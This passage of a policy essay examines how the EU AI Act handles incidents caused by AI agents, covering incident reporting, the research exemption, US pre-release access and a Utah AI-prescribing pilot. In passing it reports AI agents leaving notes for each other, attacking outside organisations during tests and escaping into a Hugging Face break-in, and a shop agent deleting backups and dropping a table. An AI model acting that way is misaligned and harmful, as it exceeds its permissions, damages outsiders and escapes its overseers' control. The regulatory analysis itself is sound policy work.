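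The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is used for. They cover listed areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late.

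| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | The model's developer | The system's provider, with some duties for the deployer |
| Main duties | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Manage risks and quality; monitor the system after release; report serious incidents |
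| Who receives incident reports | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| When the requirements apply | Since 2 August 2025 | From 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

This division doesn't quite match the one between model and loop. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's use as well as from its development. The European Commission can also look beyond the weights when it decides whether a further model poses systemic risk. It can consider the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to a question-and-answer document it published.

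The high-risk rules cover the system better than its surroundings. Article 15 mentions feedback loops only for systems that keep learning after release, and the risk it describes is that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Under the transition rules, a system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is covered only after a significant change to its design, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company's agent that helps run a water network could therefore remain exempt after engineers replaced half the pumps it controls, as long as the agent's design stayed the same.

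Probably neither set of rules covers the online shop. Editing code and managing orders aren't on the high-risk list, and one shop's lost orders aren't a systemic risk. The developer may have to test the model under Article 55, but the Act doesn't seem to require anyone to check the shop's backups.

Supervision is also divided. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure, systems that come from the same company or group as the model inside them. For these systems, it can enter company premises in the EU, order access to the system and appoint outside experts, so its inspectors could see a model and its harness together. But national authorities still supervise that company's customers. If the shop built its own harness around another company's model, a national authority would supervise the system and the AI Office would supervise the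 model.

### The duty to report serious incidents

Under Article 55, developers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

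The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", in a passage that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

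So the duty belongs to the model's developer, but the events that trigger it happen in closed loops, most of which the developer can't observe. According to the website Agent Liability EU, deployers of high-risk systems must notify the system's provider if they have reason to think the system poses a risk. But that provider may not be the model's developer, and the shop's agent probably isn't high-risk, in which case the shop wouldn't have this duty.

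The definition also requires harm, so in the terms of Leveson's hazard analysis it covers losses but not hazards. When OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for each other in May, nobody was hurt, so on a plain reading OpenAI had nothing to report. The shop's deleted backups wouldn't count either, though they were the last warning before it lost its orders. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which deals with high-risk systems, describes incident reporting as an "early warning system". Reports of harm can warn other companies, but they come too late to help the first victim. A duty to report hazards would give earlier warning, but the authorities would have many more reports to read.

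OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

### Whether the Act covers incidents during testing

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply and shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. In October, the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose agents had also attacked outside organisations during tests. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

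On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies' most obvious defence is the research exemption in Article 2(8). It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system goes on the market or into service, according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so legal experts doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

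The text partly supports the Commission. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A company could answer that the duty begins only when that particular model is on the market, and that it must then consider what happened during development. On this reading, Article 55 does not apply to a model that is never released, however much damage it does.

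Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, offers an argument that would narrow the exemption. Pistillo works at Apollo Research and calls the question open. The argument has three steps:

1. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the Union.
2. When a company builds its own model into such a system, the Act's introductory text treats the model as being on the market.
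3. The exemption for testing therefore ends once the company's staff start using the model for real work, even if no customer can buy it.

A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks it is narrow and doesn't extend to research aimed at products.

This argument would help the Commission only if the company was already using the model for something besides tests. Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use probably falls outside the Act. The words "in the Union" also make the argument harder to apply to a laboratory in California. Whether the Act covers the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack may depend on whether OpenAI's staff were using it in their daily work, and where.

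The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as something a company does outside the laboratory to gather data. An accidental escape doesn't clearly fit that definition, even though the agents acted on real systems.

The exemption is based on the assumption that the effects of a test stay inside the laboratory. Whether it applies depends on how close a model is to the market, but the damage to Hugging Face depended on what the agents could reach. A model with internet access can harm outsiders whether or not it is for sale. This seems a good reason for lawmakers to change the exemption, but a weaker one for courts to reinterpret it. The problem isn't confined to two companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar testing incident in September.

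### Access before release and supervision in use

US federal policy has also focused on models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

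In 30 days, government testers could run a model many thousands of times, but only in environments they had built themselves.

Utah took almost the opposite approach in October 2026, when it began a pilot with a single system in use. An AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review decisions after they are made, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

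If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate is probably below about 3%, and 500 without an error would lower that bound to about 0.6%. Either rate might be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

The loop also changes between stages. For the first 100 patients, the physician is part of it and can stop a bad prescription. After that, a patient may be using the treatment before anyone checks the decision. Good results in the first stage are therefore evidence that the AI chooses well, but weaker evidence about what happens to patients when it makes a mistake.

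Weekly samples can miss a new fault for weeks. Suppose physicians check 20 cases a week, and an update introduces an error that affects 1% of patients. There is about a 45% chance that the physicians won't have seen an affected case after four weeks. If the company replaced the underlying model, the state would have good reason to restart from the first stage.

Utah can supervise this loop without access to the model's weights, because it knows the permitted treatments and has physicians who can recognise a bad decision. But the evidence covers one product and one condition. The federal approach covers a model that may run in thousands of products, but it provides little evidence about any particular one.

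### The argument over who should have the duty

Duties concerning the model are easier to assign and enforce. Few companies train the most capable models, and a regulator can identify them before anything goes wrong. Suppose an authority can complete 300 inspections a year. It could inspect every frontier model several times, but only 3% of 10,000 shops. A developer can also afford specialists more easily than a small shop can.

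Critics reply that this leaves nobody responsible for the loop's risks. The developer can do everything Article 55 requires and the shop can still lose its orders, because no one was required to check that dropping the old table was safe.

"Nobody" is an exaggeration in the shop's case. The shop pays for its own mistakes, so it has a reason to keep backups, and EU data-protection law applies if the orders contain personal data. The reply is much stronger when the harm falls on outsiders, or when two companies' agents jointly cause it. If the supplier's agent misreads a message from the shop's agent and cancels 500 orders, each company may be able to show that its agent worked as intended.

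Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should be responsible for it would give each company some duties. The developer would answer for the model's general tendencies, the builder of the agent for the harness, and the shop for permissions and backups. That seems better than making the developer responsible for everything, as long as small deployers' duties stay in proportion to the harm their agents could do. The principle wouldn't settle who answers for the cancelled orders unless the shop and the supplier also agreed on who had to check messages between their agents.

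### What the parties would have to tell each other

Each of these duties requires information that another company holds. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the Act's documentation rules, lets authorities ask for a model's evaluation results, while companies that build systems on the model must receive enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations", subject to protection for trade secrets. Open-source models are exempt from both requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

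A good general understanding wouldn't be enough for the shop. To use the developer's tests in its own safety argument, it would have to know how closely their conditions resembled its own. The following exchange would give each party most of what it needs:

| From | To | Information | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The agent's builder | The exact version; the harness, prompts and length of runs in each test; failure rates and known bad habits | To judge whether the tests apply to this agent |
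| The agent's builder | The shop | What the agent can reach, which commands the harness blocks, and what it may drop from memory | To set permissions and decide what to back up |
| The shop | The builder and the developer | Failures and near misses, with the commands, the permissions and the state of the database; the total number of runs | To find faults that recur elsewhere and estimate how often they occur |
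| All three | Regulators and outside testers | The same model and harness, the logs, and a test copy of the environment | To check the companies' claims independently |

Public collections of incidents don't include the total number of runs, so reporting it would fill a gap. But the shop may hesitate to share its logs, which contain customers' data, and a developer may not want to publish weaknesses that attackers could use. Confidential reports to a regulator would help with both problems, but then the regulator would have to warn other companies without revealing the details.

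The Act already requires some cooperation of this kind in the supply chain for high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment added fines for companies that don't cooperate. The European Commission is also preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain. For agents like the shop's, most of this exchange would depend on contracts, and a small shop has little bargaining power with a large developer.

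If the developer announces a new version on the day it replaces the old one, the shop can't repeat its tests before the agent changes. The developer would have to give notice and keep the old version available until its customers had finished testing.
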